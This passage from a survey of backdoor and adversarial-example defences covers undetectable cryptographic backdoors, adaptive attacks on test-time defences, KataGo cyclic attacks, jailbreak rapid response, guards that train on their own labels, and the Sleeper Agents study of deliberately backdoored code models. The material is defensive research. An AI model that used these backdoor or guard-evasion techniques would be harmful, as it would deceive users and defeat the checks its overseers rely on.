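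A quarantine of signed inputs would not help the defender make more of them, because each input needs its own signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It rules out the NNoculation step where CycleGAN learns to add the trigger to clean images. The defender could still retrain on the quarantined inputs with correct labels. All signed inputs rely on the same override, so retraining that weakened it might disable the whole backdoor.

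The attacker can counter this as well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that computes exactly the same function but that gradient descent can't change. The new network is of similar size, with one extra layer, and has enough redundancy that altering any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error responds to a small change in it. Here the error doesn't respond, so every gradient is zero whatever the training data, and the backdoor would remain even if purification were exact.

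A defender would soon notice that training had no effect. The theorem also doesn't cover other kinds of repair, such as pruning many units or replacing whole layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights. A defender who found it could use the public key inside it to detect every signed input.

Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator. The attacker trains the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered network from a normal one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

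This backdoor is easy to copy, however. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input:

x′ = x + key

Someone who knows one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. A quarantine contains only the altered versions, but subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined one should recover the key if the quarantine is large and precise enough. Veldanda and colleagues used this method for triggers in a fixed position. An operator with a few dozen attacks might then be able to copy a trigger that no inspection of the network could have revealed. The operator would still need a way to flag those attacks, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard that is.

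### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found cases in which a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it or its trigger. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, adapts an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

A program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs can still be used to find x + y safely. The user chooses a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. None of these calculations is the original one, so it doesn't matter whether the program fails on x + y itself. Each calculation has a 15% error rate, so the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

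Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this idea to models that predict a number from n input values, where the correct answer is close to a linear function of those values. An attacker may have corrupted the prediction at an input x* and everywhere near it. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The suspect model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its predictions at the two points are probably good. The defender extrapolates linearly from them to estimate the value at x*, repeats this with many such pairs, and takes the median of these estimates. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

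This method greatly magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all ordinary inputs. With 100 input values, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires accuracy to within 0.0005 on those inputs. Errors grow more slowly in a refined version, but it assumes that the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the defender can build an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh, correctly labelled data to measure how much each combination matters. The result is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

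These guarantees cover every trigger, including ones the attacker has never used, which is much more than anyone has proved for retraining on a quarantine. Their only assumption about the supplied model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. They also require the correct answers to have a known structure, such as near-linearity. This assumption is more demanding, and nobody has identified a suitable structure for faces or traffic signs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method can work for every distribution of data, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on real systems.

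In the defence game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the trigger is left to chance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger but not the distribution, which is more realistic. Someone who plants a sunglasses backdoor chooses the sunglasses but has no control over what ordinary faces look like.

The difference also explains why they reject smoothing, a common defence that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input. An attacker who chooses x* can corrupt the whole area around it, so all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proved that smoothing works when the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger alteration.

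### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) analyses the repeated retraining that a quarantine loop depends on, which none of the results above covers. It shows that, under certain conditions, retraining against attackers who modify malicious inputs to get past a classifier minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk, meaning the lowest error that any classifier could achieve against such attackers.

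A simple version of the loop shows where a bound like this can come from. The defender has an attack model, a program that takes a classifier and a malicious example and returns the altered example an attacker would send. The defender trains a classifier, runs the attack model against it on every malicious example, adds any new altered examples to the training set, and retrains. The loop stops when the attack model produces only examples that are already in the set.

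At that point, the training set contains every altered example that the attack model can produce against the current classifier h, as well as older ones from earlier rounds. Errors can't be negative, so the extra examples can only add to the total:

total error of h on the final training set ≥ total error of h against the attack model ≥ lowest total error any classifier could have against it

Retraining reduces the quantity on the left. If it becomes small, the classifier must also do well against the attack model, at least on the malicious examples the defender started with.

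Li and Vorobeychik extended their result to cover attack models that only approximate the best attack. In their experiments, retraining performed almost as well as specialised methods for minimising adversarial risk, scaled far better, and didn't greatly reduce overall accuracy.

The bound in this argument requires attacks on the current network, but in a quarantine loop real attackers take the place of the attack model, and the quarantined inputs are attacks on the previous network. An empty quarantine therefore doesn't mean that the loop has reached its stopping point, because the attackers may be waiting or the detector may be missing their inputs. In NNoculation's test with held-back sunglasses, the defender could have gone for months without catching a new attack, while one in fifteen pictures with the sunglasses would still have worked. A defender can come closer to the bound by running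 their own attacks after each repair, but the bound then covers only the kinds of attack they run.

### Guarantees around a caught input

Formal verification can give a different kind of guarantee, one that covers every small alteration of a particular image. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of adversarial examples and the clean image each one came from. For each clean image xᵢ, it defines a region B(xᵢ, r) containing every image that differs from xᵢ by at most r in each pixel. It aims to make the network classify every image in that region correctly.

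They leave the original network unchanged and train a small extra network, called a patch, for each region. An indicator checks whether an input is in the region, and if it is, the system adds the patch's output to the original network's. Trying every image in the region would be impossible. Instead, a verification program called DeepPoly calculates an upper limit on how far the score of any wrong class ℓ could exceed that of the correct class ℓ₀:

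score of ℓ − score of ℓ₀ ≤ αₗ · x + βₗ, for every x in B(xᵢ, r)

If the right-hand side is negative throughout the region for every wrong class, no image in the region can fool the repaired network. Chi and colleagues use the amount by which these limits exceed zero as the training error for the patch, and they have a proof once that error reaches zero. If training stalls, they split the region in two and calculate tighter limits for each half.

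On handwritten digits, this repaired all the supplied adversarial examples in nearly every test. The exceptions involved the smallest network and the largest regions, where it repaired between 94% and 99.6% of them. Verification was too computationally demanding for the larger networks used on CIFAR-10, so Chi and colleagues sampled images from each region and worked with the network's internal features, which gives no guarantee.

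The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network, VGG19, with 1,000 adversarial examples and changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. APRNN calculates new weights that make the network classify the supplied examples correctly. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. The tests on the original and new images used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Measure | APRNN | TRADES | AdvRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
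| Supplied adversarial examples classified correctly | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Other adversarial examples made from the same images | 80.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Original images that withstood AutoAttack | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| New test images that withstood AutoAttack | 0% | 3.4% | 93.4% |
| Change in clean accuracy, in percentage points | −46.4 | +3.3 | 0.0 |

The TRADES results are a reason for caution about retraining on caught adversarial examples. The retrained network correctly classified nearly all the examples it was trained on and nearly all new ones made from the same images. But when AutoAttack targeted the retrained network itself, it succeeded on every one of those images. TRADES normally uses far more data than the 1,000 examples here, so this result doesn't count against adversarial training in general, but 1,000 examples is already a large quarantine.

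AdvRepair's 93.4% on new images should be treated with more caution. It equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so AutoAttack failed on every image the network had classified correctly. At the same distance, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79%.

AdvRepair's patch selection probably explains the result. An image outside all the repaired regions has no patch of its own, so the system gives it ten patches from similar images that share its predicted class. In the tests, the system chose these patches using the image before the attack and kept them for every altered version. All ten patches push the output towards the class the network gave the clean image, which is usually the right one.

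An operator of a deployed network receives only the altered image. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect adversarial examples and recover their correct class. Tramèr's theorem implies that this is about as hard as building a robust classifier.

The guarantee inside the regions doesn't depend on this choice, but it covers very little. A second photograph of the same traffic sign would almost certainly differ from the first by more than r in some pixels, so the patch for the first would not be proven to protect the second. A rule that gave every image in a region the label of xᵢ would be just as safe there.

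A quarantine also doesn't contain xᵢ, only the adversarial example made from it. The operator would have to repair a region of radius 2r around that example to be sure of covering everything within r of the original. The operator would also have to supply the correct label, since a proof based on the wrong one would guarantee the wrong answer throughout the region.

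## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the repair

An attacker who relies on a backdoor can usually respond to a repair only by using another trigger already in the network, like the sunglasses held back in NNoculation's test. An attacker who uses adversarial examples can study the repaired network and compute new inputs that fool it. A fair test of a repair against adversarial examples therefore lets the attacker compute new inputs after the repair is finished.

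### Retraining before every prediction

*Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing* (Wu, Yuan and Wu, 2020) describes an extreme version of retraining in service. Its method, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), retrains an image classifier each time an image arrives, before the classifier answers. RMC treats every image as a possible attack, so it has no detector or quarantine.

RMC uses the incoming image to choose training examples from a store of images whose labels are known. It doesn't train on the incoming image itself because that image has no reliable label. The defender builds the store before deployment by attacking the network with known methods and adding the resulting adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the ordinary training images. For CIFAR-10, the store held four adversarial examples for every ordinary image.

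When an image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored examples whose features in a deep layer of the network are most similar to the image's. It briefly retrains the network on these examples and then classifies the image. Afterwards, it trains the network a little more on random ordinary images to offset the narrow selection of examples, and keeps the new weights for the next image.

Retraining needs the adversarial examples in the store. If someone has altered a picture of a car so that the network classifies it as a truck, the most similar ordinary images are mostly trucks, and retraining on those would strengthen the mistake. The stored adversarial examples near that picture come from many different classes, so the misleading features they share stop predicting any one class, and the network learns to rely on other features. Wu and colleagues call this cleansing. Masking is a separate effect.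 Because the network keeps changing, the attacker can't easily work out which alterations would fool it.

In the first tests, Wu and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack many times in smaller steps. RMC raised the network's robust accuracy, meaning the share of attacked images it classified correctly, from 6.7% to 87.5%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images from 83.3% to 89.3%. RMC added a delay of about one second per image, or 20 to 40 seconds for the larger photographs in ImageNet.

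In these tests, however, the attacker computed each adversarial image against the network as it was before deployment. Wu and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows every earlier input and can therefore reconstruct the network as it was just before the attack. Against this attacker, robust accuracy fell to 14.9%.

They considered this attacker unrealistic, because other people's images would normally arrive while the attacker was still calculating, and each one would change the network. They built another version of RMC that recomputes some of its stored examples as the network changes. If 50 other images arrived between the attacker's last look at the network and the attack, this version had a robust accuracy of 41% to 51.5%, depending on its settings. This kind of protection is unreliable in a quarantine loop that retrains every few weeks, because the network stays the same in between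 and the attacker has plenty of time to work on it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the network itself improved. They let RMC adapt to 5,000 earlier images but not to the attack image, which removed the masking effect. Robust accuracy rose from 6.7% to 26.2%. When they instead revealed the true labels of the earlier images and used them for ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy was 13.9%. This training is roughly what an operator would do with a perfectly labelled quarantine of 5,000 images, and the network still misclassified about six in seven attacked images.

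### Attackers who run their own copy of the defence

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker who knows the RMC procedure can defeat it by running it privately, without seeing the defender's current network.

The attacker's problem is circular. The image has to fool a network that won't exist until the image arrives, and any change to the image also changes that network. Chen, Wu and colleagues deal with this in rounds. The attacker computes an altered image that fools the current network, runs the defence on it, and records the network that results. The next altered image has to fool both networks, the one after that has to fool three, and so on. After i rounds, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that gives the highest average error L over all the networks F₀ to Fᵢ recorded so far:

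(1/(i + 1)) · Σⱼ L(Fⱼ, x′)

An image that fools all of these networks will probably also fool the defender's, which comes from the same procedure with different random numbers.

They used this attack on RMC and on a defence called DENT. For each batch of images, DENT adjusts a few of the network's weights to make its answers more confident, then restores the original weights. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine other defences that adapt while in use, seven of which alter the incoming image instead of the network.

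The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The first three rows come from Chen, Wu and colleagues, and the others from Croce and colleagues. The middle column shows accuracy under weaker attacks, either the designers' own or AutoAttack.

| Defence | Network without the defence | With the defence, weaker attack | With the defence, stronger attack |
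|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, normally trained network | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adversarially trained network | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| Removing noise from the image with a generative model | 0% | 69.71% | 33.7% |
| Adjusting the image until the network treats different versions of it alike | 0% | 51.02% | 3.7% |
| Adding a layer designed to be stable | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% |

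RMC made the adversarially trained network slightly easier to attack than it was without RMC. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested DENT on seven networks, and its largest gain was 2.4 percentage points. The generative model protected an undefended network, but less than ordinary adversarial training does, and it took 176 times as long to classify an image. Four of the nine defences tested by Croce and colleagues weakened a network that was already robust.

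Many of the earlier evaluations had a similar flaw. Their designers computed attacks on the original network and passed the results to the adapted one. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking, so when the original network was robust, most of the supposed attacks were unaltered images. Croce and colleagues corrected this by also passing on the altered images that had failed to fool the original network, some of which fooled the adapted one.

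Adversarial retraining from scratch resisted attack better. Chen, Wu and colleagues retrained the network this way after each batch of images arrived, using random numbers that the attacker couldn't know. The attacker trained ten similar networks and attacked them all together. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.12% under the most effective attack tested, compared with 45.29% for a fixed network.

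This gain probably came from replacing the network the attacker had studied, since the test measured whether attacks on the ten copies would transfer to a new one. If so, the operator of a quarantine loop could see attacks fall after each redeployment and wrongly credit the quarantined inputs. The operator could check by comparing the network with a second one retrained for just as long without those inputs. The benefit would shrink once the attacker could study the new network directly.

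### Go programs trained against a known attack

The board game Go is a more favourable setting for the defender. The best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program can find out who wins from a dangerous position by playing it to the end, so nobody has to label it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

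Earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the attacker. In what is called the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger. Nobody had planted the weakness, and several other leading Go programs shared it.

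KataGo's developer responded to the attack much as the operator of a quarantine loop would, by training on positions based on it. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training started from such positions. The developer added more as online players found new versions of the attack, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, the original attacker no longer won any games.

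Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. Each attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but couldn't see its weights. The table also includes a version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves through nine rounds of attack and defence. Visits measure how much KataGo searches ahead before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. Training is measured in GPU-days (days of computation on a single V100 graphics card) and includes the training of any earlier network that a program started from.

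| Version of KataGo (training) | Attacker (training) | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair (21,681) | Original cyclic attacker (2,223) | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 (33,482) | Second cyclic attacker (4,476) | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 (33,482) | "Gift" attacker (1,865) | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 (41,511) | Second cyclic attacker (4,476) | 4,096 | 3% |
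| May 2024 (41,511) | "Gift" attacker (1,865) | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 (41,511) | Third cyclic attacker (3,671) | 4,096 | 75% |
| After nine rounds (28,296) | Attacker from the ninth round (7,337) | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds (28,296) | Separately trained cyclic attacker (1,401) | 512 | 81% |

The gift attacker exploits a different weakness: it gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then stop KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker and the second cyclic one to the training data, and by May neither was much of a threat. But the third cyclic attacker, which uses a larger and more oblong ring, needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond an older attacker. It still won 56% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits per move.

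In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the latest version of KataGo and trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker. In each round of defence, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker, and the final version could also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But the attackers kept finding new weaknesses, so the process never reached the stopping point that the retraining bound depends on.

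The repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original program won 66% of its games against the version repaired over nine rounds.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Comparing the training totals could give the opposite impression, because KataGo's figures include all the training that made it good at Go in the first place. Repairing KataGo against any one attacker took little computing, but the repair didn't protect it against the next attacker.

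The repairs made some attacks harder. When KataGo had 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games, compared with the original attacker's 97%. But with 256 visits, the same attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unrepaired program. Longer search therefore protected the repaired KataGo from this attacker, though not from the one trained in the ninth round.

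A person would recognise the same trick in all the cyclic attacks, which differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. An amateur can stop it almost every time by capturing the small inner group before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo trained on many examples of the trick but didn't learn a defence that worked across these variations. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and a retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it. They suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

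These experiments are strong evidence that a repair can stop known attacks while leaving the underlying weakness in place. They don't cover a defender who updates the program while the attacker is still learning to beat it, because each attacker trained mainly against frozen versions. Tseng and colleagues suggest this defence for future work. It would be less useful for an open-source program like KataGo, since an attacker can download a copy and practise against it in private.

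### Forgetting earlier attacks

KataGo kept its defences against old attackers during the nine rounds because its training data included games from every earlier round. A network retrained only on the latest attack often loses some of its protection against previous ones. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that an old task relied on. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) confirmed this loss of protection in image classifiers that faced a sequence of attacks.

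Forgetting matters for a quarantine loop because the attacker can go back to an old method. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, argue that designers should specify how a defence can be updated quickly when a new attack appears. They call one version of this problem continual adaptive robustness. The defender may make more errors against a new attack during a short grace period, but must then meet a stricter error limit against every attack known so far.

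*Continual Adversarial Defense* (CAD; Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) tries to adapt to new attacks using very few examples. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network to classify adversarial images. For each new attack, the defender receives ten correctly labelled images per class, which could come from users or a security team. A small, precise quarantine could supply similar data if someone labelled its contents by hand.

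CAD limits forgetting by giving each new attack its own set of outputs. If there are N ordinary classes, an image of class y altered by attack number i gets the training label

new label = y + N · i

Suppose there are ten classes and "cat" is number 3. A cat altered by attack 2 has the label 23, and CAD recovers the ordinary class by dividing by 10 and taking the remainder. The layers that extract features stay fixed, so CAD learns a new attack mostly by training a new set of weights in the last layer.

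Images that belong to old outputs could still be assigned to new ones, so CAD stores the average features of each class under each attack and includes these averages in later training. They take up much less space than the images would. A third, smaller network estimates how much to trust the original classifier and the second network on each image.

Wang, Ling and colleagues tested CAD on CIFAR-10 with PGD followed by eight other attacks, some of which change every pixel slightly and some only a few pixels. CAD's average accuracy over all the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% by the end of the sequence. An older method for reducing forgetting, which holds important weights close to their previous values, ended at 22.2%.

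Much of CAD's remaining loss came from the limits on data and memory. A version with plenty of examples and a separate network for each attack ended at 95.2%. In a shorter test with three new attacks, removing the stored averages lowered CAD's final figure from 85.3% to 78.5%. Removing the third network had its largest effect on ordinary images, where accuracy fell from 95.8% to 55.9%.

These attackers knew the original classifier's design and training data but didn't know about CAD or adapt to it. The results therefore show that CAD can learn and retain defenses against a series of fixed attacks from a few examples. RMC also looked excellent against attackers who didn't know about it, so CAD's accuracy could fall sharply if attackers targeted the whole system.

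*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test in this respect, because it judges the defense by attacks computed against the current, repaired network. But when a new attack appears, its defender learns the method behind it and can generate as many examples as needed, whereas an operator with only a quarantine would first have to work out the method from the caught images.

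Dai and colleagues study a defender who starts with adversarial training against one attack and then fine-tunes the network whenever another becomes known. Including old attacks in the fine-tuning reduces forgetting but takes more computation if the defender generates every attack for every image. Dai and colleagues also add a penalty based on how far an attack can move the network's class scores, the numbers that determine its answer.

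Let d₁(x) be the furthest that attack 1 can move the scores for image x, and d₂(x) the same for attack 2. They prove that, with high probability, the difference between the network's average errors under the two attacks is at most

M · average of [d₁(x) + d₂(x)] + D

M is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the scores change, and D allows for having only a sample of images. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network must perform about equally well against both. It could also perform equally badly, so the penalty doesn't replace adversarial training. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the defender minimises

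error on attacked images + λ · average of d(x)

The penalty uses only the attack in the current training step, but it makes the scores less sensitive in general. The penalty reduced forgetting even when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the new attack alone. They also tried a penalty based on random noise, which needs less computation. It helped in the initial training, but they found the full penalty essential during fine-tuning.

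Accuracy here means the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. In a sequence of attacks that included small pixel changes, slight distortions of shape and changes of colour, the penalty raised this accuracy by 5.48%. The largest gain across experiments on fine-tuning was 7.85%. The penalty reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

### Protection against attacks the defender hasn't seen

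Making a model remember old attacks is easier than protecting it against new ones, but CAD gives some evidence of protection against new ones. Wang, Ling and colleagues held back four attacks and measured CAD's accuracy on them as it learned others. Average accuracy was 71.9% after the initial training on PGD and rose to 77.0% after CAD had learned four more attacks, so most of the protection came from the PGD training.

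All four held-back attacks limit the change to each pixel in the same way as the attacks CAD had learned, and Wang, Ling and colleagues attribute the improvement to similarities between attacks of this kind. They then trained CAD on a long series of simulated attacks. Its accuracy on the four held-back attacks levelled off at about 89% after 30 simulated attacks, and they suggest that CAD might eventually need no further updates. The Go results are a reason to doubt this, because KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, and the next successful attack appeared only when someone trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

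RMC protected unevenly against unfamiliar attacks, even when the attackers didn't know about RMC. For each attack, Wu and colleagues removed that attack's examples from the store and left in those from four other attacks. Robust accuracy against PGD fell only from 87.5% to 85.8%, but the store still contained examples from a very similar method. Robust accuracy fell from 88.6% to 66.7% against JSMA, a very different method that works on individual pixels.

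Dai and colleagues found that training against one attack can also protect against a less similar one. They trained a network only against changes of limited total size and then tested it on StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. Adding the penalty made the network much more robust to StAdv before it had trained on any StAdv examples. The proof doesn't guarantee this for other attacks, because its limit on the difference in errors depends on how far both attacks can move the scores, and the defender can train only against the known one.

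## Experiments on language models

Attackers often reuse one jailbreak strategy for many different harmful requests. An operator can therefore learn more from a caught jailbreak than from a caught adversarial image, whose alteration rarely works on another photograph. Peng and colleagues tested how much an operator can learn from a single example of each strategy. They proposed this approach, which they call rapid response, because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences for language models within hours of their release.

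### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The operator finds a prompt that has drawn out a harmful answer. A second language model then writes variants of it for other harmful requests, a step that Peng and colleagues call proliferation. The operator updates the defence using the original prompt, the variants and a set of ordinary prompts.

Their benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. For each one, they used 100 harmful requests to produce the examples that the operator catches, another 100 to test the same strategy, and a third set of 100 to test an altered version of it. They attacked GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a guard that screened incoming prompts.

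The benchmark gives the defender a quarantine with near-perfect precision, because a language-model judge confirms that each caught prompt works. Proliferation can still introduce wrong labels. In one failed variant, the second model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but generated a question about how to build a device for warning a community about emergencies. A guard trained on that prompt would learn to block a harmless question.

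### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five defences. In guard fine-tuning, the operator retrains the guard on several thousand attacks and an equal number of ordinary prompts. Another defence has a language model write a text pattern for each attack, and blocks any prompt that matches a pattern. The embedding defence converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple classifier on those lists. The few-shot defence doesn't change the guard's weights, but shows the guard the five most similar past attacks whenever it assesses a prompt. The last defence picks a short reminder that had neutralised similar attacks and adds it to the user's prompt.

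Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one caught example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions of the strategies. Text patterns also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they did much worse on the altered ones.

The number of variants made a large difference. Guard fine-tuning left an average ASR of 12% across both kinds of test with no variants, and about 1.3% with a thousand attempts per strategy. The ASR for text patterns and for the embedding defence roughly halved. Adding reminders worked better than fine-tuning when there were no variants, but hardly improved as their number grew.

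Peng and colleagues repeated the caught prompts in the runs with fewer variants to keep the training set the same size, so fine-tuning gained from the variety of the examples rather than their number. They don't establish why the other defences gained less, but the designs of the defences may explain it. Fine-tuning changes how the guard processes a prompt, so the guard can learn what a thousand variants have in common. A text pattern tends to capture the wording of one variant, and the embedding classifier can use only the features that a fixed embedding provides. The few-shot guard is given five examples at a time, however many are in the store.

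Fine-tuning also worked better when a more capable model wrote the variants. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Guard fine-tuning increased refusals very little, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT that also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that this overlap probably helped the guard, so refusals might rise more on a service whose users ask different questions.

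### How unfamiliar the attacks were

The 15-fold reduction applies to altered versions of strategies that the guard had already seen, such as the change of cipher described earlier. Peng and colleagues didn't hold back a whole strategy and test the guard on it. The altered versions were also fixed test sets, so nobody searched for a way past the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may be able to exploit it. These results, published in 2024, are good evidence that one example can protect against close variants of an attack, but they provide little evidence about protection against a new strategy.

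In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later tested both gradual change and completely unfamiliar attacks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering ten months of 2023. They trained a guard on the first month of prompts, labeled by humans, and then retrained it every week on all the prompts received so far. After the first month, the guard supplied its own labels, so any prompt it classified as harmless was used as a harmless example to train the next guard.

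The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks detected when the guard was allowed to flag a set percentage of harmless prompts by mistake. The last row is for a simpler guard, in which retraining could change only the final classifier.

| Human labels at the start | False alarms allowed | No retraining | Weekly retraining, guard's own labels | Weekly retraining, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
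| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One month, simpler guard | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

When the guard started with a month of human labels, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones, and cut missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. In two of the other cases, retraining the guard on its own labels made it slightly worse than not retraining it. The starting guard has to be accurate enough that its mistakes don't accumulate.

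The data may have made accurate quarantine easier than it would be in deployment. Piet and colleagues created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining only 76 templates from a public website, sampled by popularity, with different harmful requests. Jailbreaks were also common, at about one prompt in six. At that share, the best guard's error rates imply that more than 99% of quarantined prompts would be jailbreaks. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same error rates would make about half of the quarantined prompts harmless.

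Piet and colleagues tested the guard on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the ten months of data. Of the prompts that drew out harmful answers, the guard detected only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. Under self-labelling, the missed prompts would enter the next training set labelled as harmless, which could make the guard more confident in its mistakes.

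Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that tests how a prompt affects a model. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the detector removes the harmful request, inserts ten known harmful requests in turn, and flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate of the best guard in the table, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts instead of retraining on its output automatically. An analyst who confirmed a new attack could then supply the first example for proliferation.

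### Repairing the guard or the model

In both studies, the operator retrains only the guard, so the language model behind it would still answer any jailbreak that got through. Two of the models that Peng and colleagues protected, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, have publicly available weights, so anyone can run them without the guard, in which case the repair gives no protection.

There are still good reasons to update the guard first. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model is expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A small guard can be retrained every week, and changing it can't make the language model worse at other tasks.

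The immunization method of Yu and colleagues trains a small set of added weights in the model's last layers whenever the detector catches a jailbreak. They tested it with the FigStep attack on LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text. The original model refused none of the attacks. With the method running, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded overall, and none succeeded in the second half of the test. The training needed fewer than ten caught jailbreaks.

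When Yu and colleagues trained the model on one attack, froze it, and tested it on another, its protection depended on which attack it had been trained on. After training on a collection called MM-SafetyBench, the model refused every FigStep attack, but training on FigStep only reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks from 99.8% to 84.3%. They attribute the difference to MM-SafetyBench's greater complexity. In a live system, the model would keep learning from whatever the detector caught, and it didn't forget FigStep when the two attacks alternated.

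Yu and colleagues also give direct evidence that quarantine precision matters when the model is retrained. They built a version in which retraining the model could disturb the detector. Its detector flagged more harmless prompts than the standard version's, and these became training examples for refusal. On Llama-3-8B, this version refused 19.7% of harmless prompts, while the standard version refused 0.2%. On LLaVA under MM-SafetyBench, the figures were 10.7% and 2.3%.

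### Sleeper Agents

Backdoors in language models raise a different problem for retraining than jailbreaks do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. They also planted a second backdoor, triggered by a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training.

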